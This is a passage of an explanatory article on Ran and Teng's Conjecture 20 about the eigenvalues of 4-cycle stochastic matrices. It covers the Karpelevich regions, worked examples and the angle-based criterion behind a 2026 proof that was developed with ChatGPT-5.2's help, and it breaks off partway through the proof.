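# Ran and Teng's Conjecture 20 on 4-cycle stochastic matrices and its proof with ChatGPT-5.2

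## What is an eigenvalue region, and what was known before 2024?

Ran and Teng's Conjecture 20 describes which complex numbers can be eigenvalues of the 4×4 matrices for a random walk around a one-way loop of four states. André Ran and Zhixuan Teng proposed it in 2024, and Vagenende, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) proved it in *On the Spectral Region of 4-Cycle Stochastic Matrices*. Their team at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) worked out the argument in conversations with ChatGPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, and checked and repaired it by hand. The conjecture grew out of a question Andrey Kolmogorov asked in the 1930s about all matrices of probabilities.

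### Markov chains and their eigenvalues

A row-stochastic matrix is a square table of nonnegative numbers in which each row sums to 1. It gives the step probabilities of a Markov chain, a system that hops between finitely many states and whose next move depends only on where it is now. The entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j. One useful example with four states involves no chance at all. State 1 always moves to 2, state 2 to 3, state 3 to 4, and state 4 back to 1:

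```
      0  1  0  0
C  =  0  0  1  0
      0  0  0  1
      1  0  0  0
```

This matrix is irreducible, which means that the chain can get from every state to every other in one step or several.

An eigenvalue of a matrix A is a number λ such that Av = λv for some list of numbers v, not all zero, called an eigenvector. For a Markov chain with transition matrix A, let v give each state a score. The i-th entry of Av is then the expected score one step after the chain is in state i, and the equation requires this to be λ times the score of state i, for every i. If all states have the same nonzero score, the equation holds with λ = 1, so 1 is an eigenvalue of every row-stochastic matrix. The eigenvalues are the roots of the characteristic equation det(λI − A) = 0, where I is the identity matrix. For a 4×4 matrix, this is a polynomial equation of degree four, so it has four roots, counting repeats,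 some of which may be complex.

Finding the eigenvalues of C does not require a determinant. The equation Cv = λv means that v₂ = λv₁, v₃ = λv₂, v₄ = λv₃ and v₁ = λv₄. Substituting each of these into the next gives v₁ = λ⁴v₁, so λ⁴ = 1 and the eigenvalues are 1, i, −1 and −i.

A complex number λ = a + ib is a point in the plane. Its modulus |λ| = √(a² + b²) is its distance from zero, and its argument is its angle from the positive real axis. Multiplying a point by λ scales its distance from zero by the modulus and rotates it by the argument. Over k steps the expected score is multiplied by λᵏ, so with a nonreal eigenvalue it rotates by the argument at each step and keeps a fraction |λ| of its size. The eigenvalue i of C has modulus 1 and gives a quarter turn per step without shrinking, which corresponds to the chain going round its loop forever.

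Now suppose a fair coin toss decides at each step whether the chain moves or stays put. Its matrix is (I + C)/2, and each eigenvalue is the average of 1 and an eigenvalue of C, which gives 1, (1+i)/2, 0 and (1−i)/2. The nonreal pair has modulus about 0.71 and angles of ±45 degrees, so every four steps their powers make half a turn and shrink to a quarter of their size. A chain that starts in state 1 is in state 1 again after 4 steps with probability 12.5%, after 8 steps with 28.1%, after 12 with 24.2% and after 16 with 25.2%. From each of these probabilities to the next, the difference from the long-run value of 25% changes sign and shrinks to a quarter of its size.

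No eigenvalue of a row-stochastic matrix can have modulus above 1. *Eigenvalues of Doubly-Stochastic Matrices* (Mashreghi, 2017) gives the short proof. From the state whose score has the largest modulus, the expected next score is λ times the current one. It is also a weighted average of scores whose moduli are no larger, so |λ| cannot exceed 1. For an irreducible chain, the number of eigenvalues with modulus exactly 1 equals the greatest common divisor of its cycle lengths. The only cycle of C has length 4, so all four eigenvalues lie on the unit circle and the chain keeps cycling through its states. The coin toss adds cycles of length 1, which leaves only the eigenvalue 1 on the circle. The largest modulus among the other eigenvalues (the subdominant eigenvalues) then governs how fast the effect of the starting state fades.

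### From one matrix to a region

The spectral region of a family of matrices is the set of all complex numbers that are an eigenvalue of at least one matrix in the family. A single 4×4 matrix contributes at most four points, but the eigenvalues of all 4×4 row-stochastic matrices, an infinite family, fill an area called the Karpelevich region K4 (Θ4 in some papers). Kn is the corresponding region for n×n row-stochastic matrices.

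Nonreal eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs a ± ib, so each region is symmetric about the real axis. Adding an isolated state that the chain never enters or leaves keeps all the old eigenvalues, so K3 lies inside K4, K4 inside K5, and so on. Each region also contains the whole segment from 0 to any of its points λ. *A proof of the Karpelevič theorem via invariant polygons* (Verbeken and Ginis, 2026) shows this as follows. Suppose λ ≠ 1 is an eigenvalue of A. Let a new chain follow A with probability t and otherwise jump to a state drawn from the stationary distribution, which a step of A leaves unchanged. The scores in v average to zero under that distribution, so the jumps add nothing to the expected score, and the eigenvalue shrinks from λ to tλ. The region is therefore determined by how far it extends from 0 in each direction.

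K1 is the single point 1, and K2 is the real interval from −1 to 1. K3 is the triangle whose corners are the three cube roots of 1, together with the segment of the real axis from −1 to −1/2.

Kirkland, Laffey and Šmigoc proved in *The Karpelevič Region Revisited* (2020) that, for n ≥ 2, every point of Kn is a subdominant eigenvalue of some n×n stochastic matrix, so every point also affects how fast some Markov chain converges.

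### Kolmogorov's question and its answer

Kolmogorov asked for a description of Kn for every n. Many papers date the question to 1937, but Munger, Nickerson and Paparella (2023), in *Demystifying the Karpelevič theorem*, give 1938 and suspect that the earlier year comes from an error in a 1959 book. According to Mashreghi's timeline, Romanovsky had already found in 1936 that Kn touches the unit circle exactly at the numbers whose q-th power is 1 for some whole number q from 1 to n.

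Dmitriev and Dynkin (1946), in *On characteristic roots of stochastic matrices*, turned the problem into one about polygons. Each row of the equation Av = λv expresses λvᵢ as a weighted average of v₁, …, vₙ. If these entries are plotted as points in the plane, then multiplication by λ sends every corner of the smallest convex polygon containing them to a point inside the polygon or on its edge. Conversely, any convex polygon with at most n corners that fits into itself in this way yields weights that form the rows of a stochastic matrix with eigenvalue λ. So λ belongs to Kn exactly when some convex polygon with at most n corners (possibly flattened to a segment) fits into itself after multiplication by λ. Using this criterion and a method of angles that the 2026 proof of the conjecture also uses, Dmitriev and Dynkin solved the problem for sizes two to five and part of it for larger sizes.

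Karpelevich gave the complete description of Kn in 1951. The region's boundary consists of Romanovsky's points and arcs that join neighbouring points, and the points of each arc satisfy a polynomial equation determined by the arc's two endpoints. The theorem has a reputation for difficulty, and Munger and colleagues call its statement "long and complicated" and the methods of proof "at best, nebulous". Đoković in 1990 and Ito in 1997 found much simpler statements. Most authors now quote Ito's version, but Ito proved only that it is equivalent to Karpelevich's, so it still depended on the 1951 proof.

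Later work replaced that proof in stages. In *A matricial view of the Karpelevič Theorem* (2016), Johnson and Paparella gave an explicit family of stochastic matrices for every arc, which Karpelevich had not done. Munger and colleagues showed that some of the arcs lie where the theorem places them and left other cases open. Verbeken and Ginis then published a self-contained proof based on the polygons of Dmitriev and Dynkin. These troubles matter little for the conjecture because it concerns four states, a case settled in 1946.

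### The shape of K4

K4 meets the unit circle at six points: 1, i, exp(2πi/3), −1, and the mirror images of i and exp(2πi/3) below the real axis. Here exp(2πi/3), about −0.5 + 0.866i, is a cube root of 1. Three arcs connect these points in the upper half-plane. In Ito's form, each arc has an equation with a parameter x that runs from 0 to 1.

| Ends of the arc | Equation | Point at x = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
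| 1 and i | (λ − 1 + x)⁴ = x⁴ | 0.5 + 0.5i |
| i and exp(2πi/3) | λ⁴ = (1 − x)λ + x | −0.176 + 0.861i |
| exp(2πi/3) and −1 | (λ² − 1 + x)² = x²λ | −0.710 + 0.303i |

The first equation has the solution λ = 1 − x + ix, so that edge is the line a + b = 1. It comes from the matrices (1 − x)I + xC, in which every state moves on with probability x and otherwise stays put. The coin-tossing chain is the case x = 1/2. Its polygon is the square with corners 1, i, −1 and −i, which are the entries of C's eigenvector for the eigenvalue i. Multiplying by (1+i)/2 turns the square by 45 degrees and shrinks it so that its corners land on the midpoints of the original sides. With any larger multiplier at that angle, the corners fall outside the original square. More generally, multiplying by λ = a + bi sends the corner at 1 to λ, and in the quarter-plane between 1 and i, λ lies in the square only if a +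 b ≤ 1.

Every nonreal eigenvalue a + ib of an n×n stochastic matrix satisfies a + |b| tan(π/n) ≤ 1. In a survey of eigenvalue problems for nonnegative matrices, Johnson, Marijuán and colleagues (2017) credit this bound to Dmitriev and Dynkin and, independently, to Karpelevich. For n = 4, the bound becomes a + |b| ≤ 1 because tan(π/4) = 1. This inequality gives one of the two boundaries in Ran and Teng's conjecture.

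The other two arcs curve inwards and come from chains that mix loops of different lengths. For the arc from i to exp(2πi/3), a suitable chain always moves from state 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, then goes from state 4 to state 1 with probability x or to state 2 with probability 1 − x. At x = 1 it runs round a loop of four states, and at x = 0 it ends up in a loop of three. For values of x in between, it sometimes takes the longer loop and sometimes the shorter one. Apart from i, all points on this arc and the arc from exp(2πi/3) to −1 have negative real parts.

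### One eigenvalue or the whole list

K4 describes the possible eigenvalues one at a time, but not which four can occur together. That question is part of the nonnegative inverse eigenvalue problem, which asks which lists of n complex numbers are the complete list of eigenvalues of some n×n matrix with nonnegative entries. Johnson and colleagues note that the problem is equivalent to the version in which every row sums to 1, so it is also a question about Markov chains.

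The numbers 1, i, −i and 1/2 each lie in K4, but no 4×4 stochastic matrix has all four as its eigenvalues. The squares of the eigenvalues of a matrix A add up to the sum of the diagonal entries of A². If A is stochastic, those entries are the probabilities that the Markov chain is back at its starting state after two steps, so their sum cannot be negative. The squares here add up to 1 − 1 − 1 + 1/4 = −3/4. With −1 in place of 1/2, the numbers are the eigenvalues of C, and their squares add up to zero because the chain for C never returns to its starting state in two steps.

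Passing such tests does not guarantee that a matrix exists. For chains in continuous time, *Can One Hear the Size of a Clock?* (2026) assigns an angle to each nonreal pair of eigenvalues, the arctangent of its decay rate divided by its rotation rate. A chain with eight states can have a pair only if the angle is at least π/14, about 0.22. The paper gives an example of eight numbers that include two such pairs, each with an angle of about 0.41. Either pair could occur alone, but they cannot occur together because the two smallest angles must add up to at least 0.898 and these add up to only 0.820.

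The whole-list problem is by far the harder of the two. Oliveira, and independently Loewy and London, solved it for up to three numbers. Meehan solved it for four, and Torre-Mayo and colleagues did so by a different method. It remains open for five or more, according to *The Nonnegative Inverse Eigenvalue Problem* (2026), a dissertation at Washington State University. Even for symmetric 5×5 matrices, results are partial, and *A New Impossibility Region for the 5×5 Symmetric Nonnegative Inverse Eigenvalue Problem* (2026) rules out another set of lists.

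The single-eigenvalue question becomes difficult again for smaller families of matrices. One such family is the doubly stochastic matrices, whose columns sum to 1 as well as their rows. In 1965 Perfect and Mirsky conjectured that the region for n×n doubly stochastic matrices is the union of the regular polygons with up to n corners, each with one corner at 1. They proved it for n = 3, and Levick, Pereira and Kribs proved it for n = 4. Mashreghi and Rivard found a counterexample for n = 5 in 2007, and Bouthat (2026), in *New Results on the Doubly Stochastic Inverse Eigenvalue Problem*, reports no known results on the conjecture for n ≥ 6. Ran and Teng restricted the family differently, by fixing which entries of the matrix are zero.

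## What did Ran and Teng conjecture, and why?

Ran and Teng published their conjecture in *The nonnegative inverse eigenvalue problem with prescribed zero patterns in dimension three*, a 2024 article in the Electronic Journal of Linear Algebra (volume 40, pages 506–537). They study the whole-list problem for nonnegative matrices with the added condition that the matrix has zeros in prescribed places. They analyze the 3×3 case fully, but in the abstract they describe their work on 4×4 matrices only as "some remarks". These remarks include two conjectures, according to *Early Evidence of Vibe-Proving with Consumer LLMs* (Verbeken, Vagenende and colleagues, 2026), the VUB team's account of how it found its proof. Conjecture 20 concerns a one-way loop of four states.

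Requiring zeros in fixed places reopens even the solved cases of the whole-list problem, because a list may belong to some nonnegative matrix but to none with those zeros. A small case shows that the permitted moves affect which lists are possible. The list 1, 1 belongs to the 2×2 identity matrix, whose chain never leaves its starting state. A two-state chain with holding probabilities α₁ and α₂ has eigenvalues 1 and α₁ + α₂ − 1, and the second equals 1 only if α₁ and α₂ are both 1. So no chain that can move between its two states has this list. Johnson, Marijuán and Pisonero (2026), in *The NIEP*, study the version of this question in which the matrix must be irreducible, for sizes below five.

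Hwang and Kim (2016), in *Various 3x3 Nonnegative Matrices with Prescribed Eigenvalues and Diagonal Entries*, prescribe the diagonal as well as the eigenvalues. For a Markov chain, this means fixing the probability of staying in each state. Ran and Teng instead choose which moves are impossible and leave the other probabilities free. A 3×3 matrix has nine entries and therefore 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of zeros, many of them the same up to a renaming of the states. A 4×4 matrix has 65,536, which partly explains why the analysis is complete for 3×3 matrices but not for 4×4 matrices.

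Structural conditions often make inverse eigenvalue problems harder, as *Non-negative persymmetric realizability of certain classes of spectra* (2026) notes in discussing matrices that are symmetric about the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The one-way loop is easier than most cases because its zeros leave only four numbers to choose.

### A chain that can only wait or advance

A zero in row i and column j forbids the direct move from state i to state j. The pattern in Conjecture 20 forbids eight of the sixteen moves. Its matrices, the 4-cycle matrices, have the form

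```
       α₁    1−α₁   0     0
A  =   0     α₂     1−α₂  0
       0     0      α₃    1−α₃
       1−α₄  0      0     α₄
```

In state k, the chain stays put with holding probability αₖ and otherwise moves to the next state, with state 4 leading back to state 1.

Chains like this describe anything that passes through a fixed cycle of stages and spends a random time in each. *On the Spectral Region of n-Cycle Stochastic Matrices* (Verbeken and Ginis, 2026), a later paper on cycles of any length, states that the chain spends 1/(1 − αₖ) steps in state k on average before it advances, and that its long-run share of time in each state is proportional to that average. If state 1 has holding probability 5/6 and the other three have holding probability 0, the average stays are 6, 1, 1 and 1 steps, so the chain spends two thirds of its time in state 1. One of the paper's applications is a chemical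 reaction cycle in which a molecule goes through a sequence of forms and never reverses.

The loop makes nonreal eigenvalues possible. If the chain can never leave state 4, so that α₄ = 1, every entry below the diagonal is zero. The eigenvalues are then the diagonal entries, which are all real.

Allowing one more kind of move also has an effect. For example, suppose a chain stays put with probability 0.3, moves one state ahead with probability 0.5 and jumps two states ahead with probability 0.2. If the four states have the scores 1, i, −1 and −i, moving one state ahead multiplies the score by i, and jumping two ahead multiplies it by −1. The expected next score is therefore 0.3 + 0.5i − 0.2 = 0.1 + 0.5i times the current one. So 0.1 + 0.5i is an eigenvalue of this chain and lies in K4, the region of eigenvalues of all 4×4 row-stochastic matrices.

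If the jumps are forbidden, can some choice of the four holding probabilities still produce the eigenvalue 0.1 + 0.5i? K4 can't settle this, because membership means only that some four-state chain has the eigenvalue, and that chain may rely on forbidden moves. Answering the question requires a separate region containing only the eigenvalues that are possible without jumps.

### The loop of three states

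The corresponding region for three states can be derived in a page of school algebra, and it is a good guide to the four-state case.

Let the chain go from state 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, and let only state 1 hold it, with probability α. Write c = 1 − α for the probability of moving on. The eigenvector equations are (λ − α)v₁ = cv₂, λv₂ = v₃ and λv₃ = v₁. The last two give v₁ = λ²v₂, and substituting this into the first gives λ²(λ − α) = c. Since α = 1 − c, the equation factors:

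λ³ − (1 − c)λ² − c = (λ − 1)(λ² + cλ + c) = 0.

The factor λ − 1 is there because every row-stochastic matrix has the eigenvalue 1. The quadratic has discriminant c² − 4c, which is negative for every c from just above 0 up to 1, so its roots are a nonreal pair a ± ib. The sum of the roots is 2a = −c and their product is a² + b² = c. Adding these two equations removes c and leaves a² + b² + 2a = 0, or

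(a + 1)² + b² = 1.

So the pair lies on the circle of radius 1 around −1 for every holding probability. At c = 1, the holding probability is 0 and the pair is the two nonreal cube roots of 1. At c = 1/2, the pair is −0.25 ± 0.661i. As c shrinks towards 0, the pair moves along the circle towards 0.

If all three states may wait, the eigenvector equations are (λ − αₖ)vₖ = (1 − αₖ)vₖ₊₁, with state 3 followed by state 1. None of the scores can be zero, since one zero would force the rest to be zero. Multiplying the three equations together and cancelling the scores gives

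(λ − α₁)(λ − α₂)(λ − α₃) = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃).

Let e₁ be the sum of the three holding probabilities and e₂ = α₁α₂ + α₁α₃ + α₂α₃ the sum of their products in pairs. Taking out the factor λ − 1 leaves λ² + (1 − e₁)λ + (1 − e₁ + e₂) = 0. For a nonreal pair this means 2a = e₁ − 1 and a² + b² = 1 − e₁ + e₂, and adding the two gives

(a + 1)² + b² = 1 + e₂.

Since e₂ cannot be negative, no nonreal eigenvalue lies inside the circle. A nonreal eigenvalue lies on the circle exactly when e₂ = 0, which means that at most one state can transition to itself.

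On the other side, every eigenvalue a + bi of an n×n stochastic matrix satisfies a + |b| tan(π/n) ≤ 1. For n = 3, this is a + √3·|b| ≤ 1. The two lines where equality holds contain the sides of the triangle K3 that meet at 1, and the eigenvalues of chains with three equal holding probabilities trace those sides.

Every nonreal point between these limits occurs. Fixing e₁ also fixes a, and making three equal holding probabilities gradually more unequal then lowers e₂ and b continuously. If e₁ is below 1, this can continue until only one holding probability is nonzero and the pair reaches the circle. If e₁ is 1 or more, it can bring the pair arbitrarily close to the real axis. The nonreal region for the loop of three is therefore the triangle K3 without the part on its left side that lies inside the circle.

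Vagenende and colleagues point out that Proposition 10 of Ran and Teng fully determines this region. The proposition is about a loop that runs from 1 to 3 to 2, but swapping the names of states 2 and 3 gives the loop used here. Ran and Teng's paper is about whole lists of eigenvalues, but it also contains a result about the region because, with three states, a single nonreal eigenvalue λ determines the whole list, which must be 1, λ and the mirror image of λ.

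### One waiting state in a loop of four

In the loop of three, one edge of the region comes from chains whose states all have the same holding probability, and the other from chains in which only one state has a nonzero holding probability. For the loop of four, the line a + b = 1 on the boundary of K4 comes from the first kind, the uniform matrices. The remaining question is where the eigenvalues of the second kind, the one-loop matrices, lie.

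Let state 1 have holding probability α = 1 − c and let the others always move on. The same substitutions as before give λ³(λ − α) = c, which factors as

(λ − 1)(λ³ + c(λ² + λ + 1)) = 0.

A nonreal eigenvalue must make the second factor zero, so c = −λ³/(λ² + λ + 1). Most complex numbers λ give a complex c when put into this formula, and a probability has to be real. To find out when it is, multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by the conjugate of the bottom, which is λ̄² + λ̄ + 1, where λ̄ = a − ib. The bottom is then a positive real number, so c is real exactly when λ³(λ̄² + λ̄ + 1) has no imaginary part. That product has three terms:

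```
λ³·λ̄²   has imaginary part   b(a² + b²)²
λ³·λ̄    has imaginary part   2ab(a² + b²)
λ³      has imaginary part   3a²b − b³
```

They add up to b·G(a,b), where

G(a,b) = (b² + a² + a)² + 2a² − b².

Because b is not zero, G must be. This is the polynomial in Conjecture 20, and Ran and Teng proved that the one-loop matrices attain the curve G = 0. Some eigenvalues along the way, computed from the cubic factor, show its course:

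| Holding probability of state 1 | Average stay there | Nonreal eigenvalue with b > 0 | Other real eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | i | −1 |
| 1/2 | 2 steps | 0.119 + 0.814i | −0.739 |
| 5/6 | 6 steps | 0.167 + 0.553i | −0.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.097 + 0.200i | −0.203 |

The curve starts at i, bulges to the right and bends back to 0. Its rightmost point is (1 + i√11)/6, where the holding probability is 5/6. This follows from treating G = 0 as a quadratic equation in b². Vagenende and colleagues compute its discriminant as −(2a + 1)(6a − 1), which is negative when a > 1/6, so the curve cannot extend further right.

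The curve reaches 0 at an angle of 60 degrees. When c is tiny, λ is also small, so λ² + λ + 1 is close to 1 and the cubic is nearly λ³ = −c. The cube roots of a negative number have angles of 60, 180 and 300 degrees. In the loop of three, the corresponding equation is nearly λ² = −c, so the circle reaches 0 at 90 degrees.

The equation G = 0 also has solutions with negative a. They form an arc that continues from i through the cube root of 1 at −0.5 + 0.866i and returns to 0 from the left. No chain corresponds to this arc, because c is above 1 or below 0 everywhere on it except at the cube root, where the formula for c breaks down.

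Verbeken and Ginis note that each one-loop matrix becomes a Leslie matrix when its states are renamed. Population biologists use Leslie matrices to project the numbers in each age group, and Kirkland had determined an eigenvalue region for the stochastic ones. The 4-cycle matrices overlap with that family but can also have loops at the other three states, so it is not obvious that the one-loop curve is still the edge of their eigenvalue region.

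### The statement of Conjecture 20

Ran and Teng conjectured that it does. In the wording that Verbeken and colleagues give, which the statement here follows, the four holding probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1 and the matrix is irreducible. The conjecture is then:

**Every nonreal eigenvalue a + ib of such a 4-cycle matrix lies in K4 and satisfies a > 0 and G(a,b) > 0.**

Every eigenvalue of a 4×4 row-stochastic matrix lies in K4, so the new content is in the other two conditions. To the right of the imaginary axis, membership of K4 amounts to a + |b| ≤ 1. Both of the other conditions are needed. For example, the point −0.4 + 0.1i belongs to K4 and has G ≈ 0.36, so the condition on G does not exclude it. The point lies outside the closed curve G = 0, below its left-hand part, and is excluded by the condition a > 0.

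Requiring the matrix to be irreducible adds nothing if every holding probability is below 1, because the chain can then always move around the whole cycle. If a holding probability were 1, the chain could never leave that state, and all the eigenvalues would be real.

The strict inequalities correspond to the strict range of the holding probabilities. A one-loop matrix has three holding probabilities equal to 0, so it is just outside the family, but its eigenvalues are limits of eigenvalues from the family. Vagenende and colleagues allow holding probabilities of 0 in their theorem, so they write G ≥ 0 and a ≥ 0. The uniform matrices with holding probabilities between 0 and 1 belong to the family under either convention, so both versions include the edge a + |b| = 1, except for its end points.

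As stated, the conjecture is a containment, meaning that all the eigenvalues lie in a region but not that every point of the region is an eigenvalue. The VUB papers differ slightly on this. Verbeken and colleagues present Conjecture 20 as the containment, add that Ran and Teng conjectured the curve to be the left boundary of the region, and describe the complete characterization as a target they themselves built from these pieces. Vagenende and colleagues write more broadly that Ran and Teng conjectured what determines the nonreal region. The difference matters somewhat because a containment can be true even if its region is larger than necessary, as with the containment in K4. But this one could not be tightened at either edge, since the uniform matrices reach one and the one-loop matrices reach, or at least approach, the other. The containment leaves open whether there are gaps in between.

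Ran and Teng based the conjecture on their proof that the one-loop matrices attain the curve and on what Verbeken and colleagues call "substantial numerical evidence". The proof rules out any boundary further to the right, but it doesn't cover chains in which several states wait. Numerical evidence is relevant to those chains, and a single eigenvalue on the wrong side of the curve would have disproved the conjecture. But numerical tests cannot check every matrix in a continuous family with four parameters, and the delicate cases are the matrices close to one-loop ones, where G is already close to 0.

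### Two points tested

To use the conjecture on a particular number, check the signs. For 0.3 + 0.4i, a² + b² + a = 0.55, so

G = 0.55² + 2(0.09) − 0.16 = 0.3225.

Here a and G are positive, and a + b = 0.7 is below 1. The conjecture allows this eigenvalue but does not give a chain that has it.

For 0.1 + 0.5i, a² + b² + a = 0.36, so

G = 0.36² + 2(0.01) − 0.25 = −0.1004.

The conjecture excludes this number, although a + b = 0.6 puts it well inside K4. It is the eigenvalue of the chain that sometimes jumped two states ahead. If the conjecture is true, a one-way loop of four states cannot have this eigenvalue, whatever its waiting times.

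The excluded region is large. For a = 0.1, K4 allows every b up to 0.9, but G is negative between its zeros at b ≈ 0.209 and b ≈ 0.858. An eigenvalue with real part 0.1 would therefore have to lie either close to the real axis or in a thin strip next to the line a + b = 1, and about 72% of the range that K4 allows would be empty.

### Why the algebra for three states does not settle four

The proof for the loop of three worked because (a + 1)² + b² − 1 equals e₂, which cannot be negative. A natural next step is to try the same approach with G.

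For four states, let e₁ again be the sum of the holding probabilities, e₂ the sum of their products in pairs and e₃ the sum of their products in threes. Once the factor λ − 1 is removed, the characteristic equation can be written as

(λ³ + λ² + λ + 1) − e₁(λ² + λ + 1) + e₂(λ + 1) − e₃ = 0.

It has three roots: the nonreal pair and one real number. In the loop of three, a and b fixed both e₁ and e₂. Now they supply two equations for three unknown sums, and the real root is free to vary. One can still get rid of e₁ by multiplying through by λ̄² + λ̄ + 1 and taking imaginary parts. After division by b, what is left is

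G(a,b) = e₂(a² + b² + 2a) − e₃(1 + 2a).

If at most two holding probabilities are nonzero, every product of three of them is zero, so e₃ = 0. Then G ≥ 0 whenever a ≥ 0, and this part of the conjecture follows immediately. For example, with holding probabilities 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, the nonreal eigenvalues are 0.25 ± 0.661i, and both sides of the formula equal 0.25.

Once a third state has a positive holding probability, the e₃ term starts to reduce G. For holding probabilities 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the nonreal eigenvalues are about 0.386 ± 0.558i. The e₂ term is 0.92 and the e₃ term subtracts 0.22, so G is 0.70.

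The formula also makes the conjecture plausible near the curve. Suppose state 1 of a one-loop matrix has holding probability α, between 0 and 1, and each of the other states is then given a very small holding probability ε. To leading order, e₂ is 3αε and e₃ is 3αε². Because e₃ is far smaller than e₂, G becomes positive and the eigenvalue moves off the curve to the permitted side.

That settles the question only very close to the curve. Further away, e₂ and e₃ can be of similar size, and the factors that multiply them depend on a and b, which depend on all four holding probabilities. The formula alone doesn't rule out the e₃ term outweighing the e₂ term somewhere.

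## How does the proof turn eigenvalues into angles?

Vagenende and colleagues keep a separate factor for each state instead of working with the sums e₂ and e₃. They replace each holding probability with an angle, then study a convex function of the four angles, whose sum is fixed. Nonreal eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, so it is enough to treat λ = a + ib with b > 0.

### The product equation

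The determinant in the characteristic equation det(λI − A) = 0 is a sum of 24 signed products of four entries, one from each row and column. For a 4-cycle matrix, almost all of these products vanish because row k of λI − A has only two entries that can be nonzero, λ − αₖ on the diagonal and −(1 − αₖ) in the next column.

Suppose a term takes the off-diagonal entry from row 1. That uses up column 2, so the term cannot take the diagonal entry of row 2 and has to take the off-diagonal one, in column 3. This uses up the diagonal position of row 3, and so on around the loop. A nonzero term therefore takes either all four diagonal entries or all four off-diagonal ones. Verbeken and Ginis give this argument for cycles of any length. In the off-diagonal term the four minus signs cancel, but a cyclic shift of four columns counts as an odd permutation, so the term enters with a minus sign. The result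 is

det(λI − A) = (λ − α₁)(λ − α₂)(λ − α₃)(λ − α₄) − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃)(1 − α₄).

So λ is an eigenvalue exactly when it satisfies the four-state version of the equation for the loop of three:

(λ − α₁)(λ − α₂)(λ − α₃)(λ − α₄) = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃)(1 − α₄).

If the chain could also jump two states ahead, more terms would survive and this product form would in general be lost.

The equation can also be understood through the eigenvector, in which the score of the next state is the score of state k multiplied by (λ − αₖ)/(1 − αₖ). This complex number rotates the score by some angle and scales it by some factor. After four steps the chain is back at its first state, so the score must return to its starting value. The four angles must therefore add up to a whole number of revolutions, and the four scaling factors must multiply to 1. The rest of the proof treats these two requirements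 separately.

### One angle for each state

Let uₖ = Arg(λ − αₖ), the angle between the positive real axis and the line from the real point αₖ to λ. Because λ lies above the real axis, uₖ is between 0 and π (180 degrees).

From 0, λ appears at the angle m = Arg(λ). As the viewpoint moves right along the axis, the direction to λ tilts further back, and it approaches M = Arg(λ − 1) as the viewpoint approaches 1. The exact relation is cot u = (a − α)/b, or

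α = a − b·cot u.

The cotangent decreases as u goes from 0 to π, so α increases with u. The holding probabilities in [0, 1) therefore correspond one-to-one with the angles in [m, M). M is excluded because the holding probabilities stay below 1.

Vagenende and colleagues work, equivalently, with the chances of moving on, tₖ = 1 − αₖ. They also write the angle as an arctangent, which in this notation is arctan(b/(a − α)), but this is correct only when α is below a. For larger α it gives a negative number, and one has to add π. The error does not affect the proof, because the cotangent formula, which they also give, holds over the whole range.

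For λ = 0.3 + 0.4i, m is arctan(4/3), about 53.13 degrees. Since λ − 1 = −0.7 + 0.4i, M is about 150.26 degrees. These two angles determine λ because the rays from 0 and 1 at these angles, respectively, meet at a single point.

The stretching factor |λ − α|/(1 − α) also depends only on the angle. Its logarithm is the function F:

F(u) = log|λ − α| − log(1 − α), where α = a − b·cot u.

(All logarithms here are natural ones.) The points α, 1 and λ form a triangle with angle u at α, π − M at 1 and M − u at λ. By the sine rule, the ratio of the sides |λ − α| and 1 − α is sin M / sin(M − u). This gives the compact form that Verbeken and Ginis use:

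F(u) = log( sin M / sin(M − u) ).

For λ = 0.3 + 0.4i, some values are:

| Holding probability α | Angle u | F(u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.13° | −0.693 |
| 0.3 | 90° | −0.560 |
| 0.6 | 126.87° | 0.223 |
| 0.9 | 146.31° | 1.976 |
| 0.99 | 149.90° | 4.379 |

The score shrinks from one state to the next when F is negative and grows when F is positive. As α approaches 1, the length |λ − α| tends to a positive number while 1 − α tends to 0, so F grows without bound.

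### The existence criterion

Multiplying complex numbers adds their angles and multiplies their moduli. The right side of the product equation is a positive real number, so the angles on the left must add up to a multiple of 2π. Each of them lies strictly between 0 and π, which puts their sum strictly between 0 and 4π. The only multiple of 2π in that range is 2π itself, so

u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ = 2π.

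In terms of the eigenvector, the scores make exactly one turn around zero as the chain goes once round its loop. (With five states the sum could also be 4π, and a proof would have to deal with both cases.)

The moduli on the two sides must agree as well. Taking logarithms turns this into

F(u₁) + F(u₂) + F(u₃) + F(u₄) = 0.

The chain with holding probabilities 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0 illustrates both conditions. One of its eigenvalues is (1 + i√7)/4, or about 0.25 + 0.661i. The angle is about 110.7 degrees at each of the two states that can wait and about 69.3 degrees at each of the other two, for a total of 360 degrees. The score grows by a factor of √2 at each of the first two states and shrinks by the same factor at each of the others, so the values of F cancel.

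A chain can satisfy one condition and miss the other. For λ = 0.3 + 0.4i, the table gives angles of 53.13 and 126.87 degrees for holding probabilities 0 and 0.6, so two states of each kind have the right total angle. But the four values of F add up to −0.94, not 0, so 0.3 + 0.4i is not an eigenvalue of that chain. The question is whether some other choice of angles works.

To state this in general, let the feasible set P consist of all lists of four angles, each at least m and below M, that add up to 2π. For each list in P, let Ψ be the sum of its four values of F. The criterion of Vagenende and colleagues is then:

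**A nonreal number λ with b > 0 is an eigenvalue of some 4-cycle matrix exactly when P is not empty and Ψ takes the value 0 somewhere on P.**

The derivation so far shows that every eigenvalue meets this condition. The converse starts with a list in P with Ψ = 0 and sets αₖ = a − b·cot uₖ for each angle. All four numbers are valid holding probabilities. The product of the λ − αₖ has angle 2π, so it is positive, and Ψ = 0 makes its size equal to the product of the 1 − αₖ. The product equation therefore holds, and the four numbers give a matrix with eigenvalue λ.

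P is convex. Along the straight line between any two lists in P, each angle stays between its two end values, so it remains at least m and below M, and the total stays at 2π. P is therefore connected, and since Ψ is continuous, it takes every value between any two of its values. So Ψ reaches 0 exactly when it takes a value ≤ 0 and a value ≥ 0 on P, which can be checked without solving Ψ = 0.

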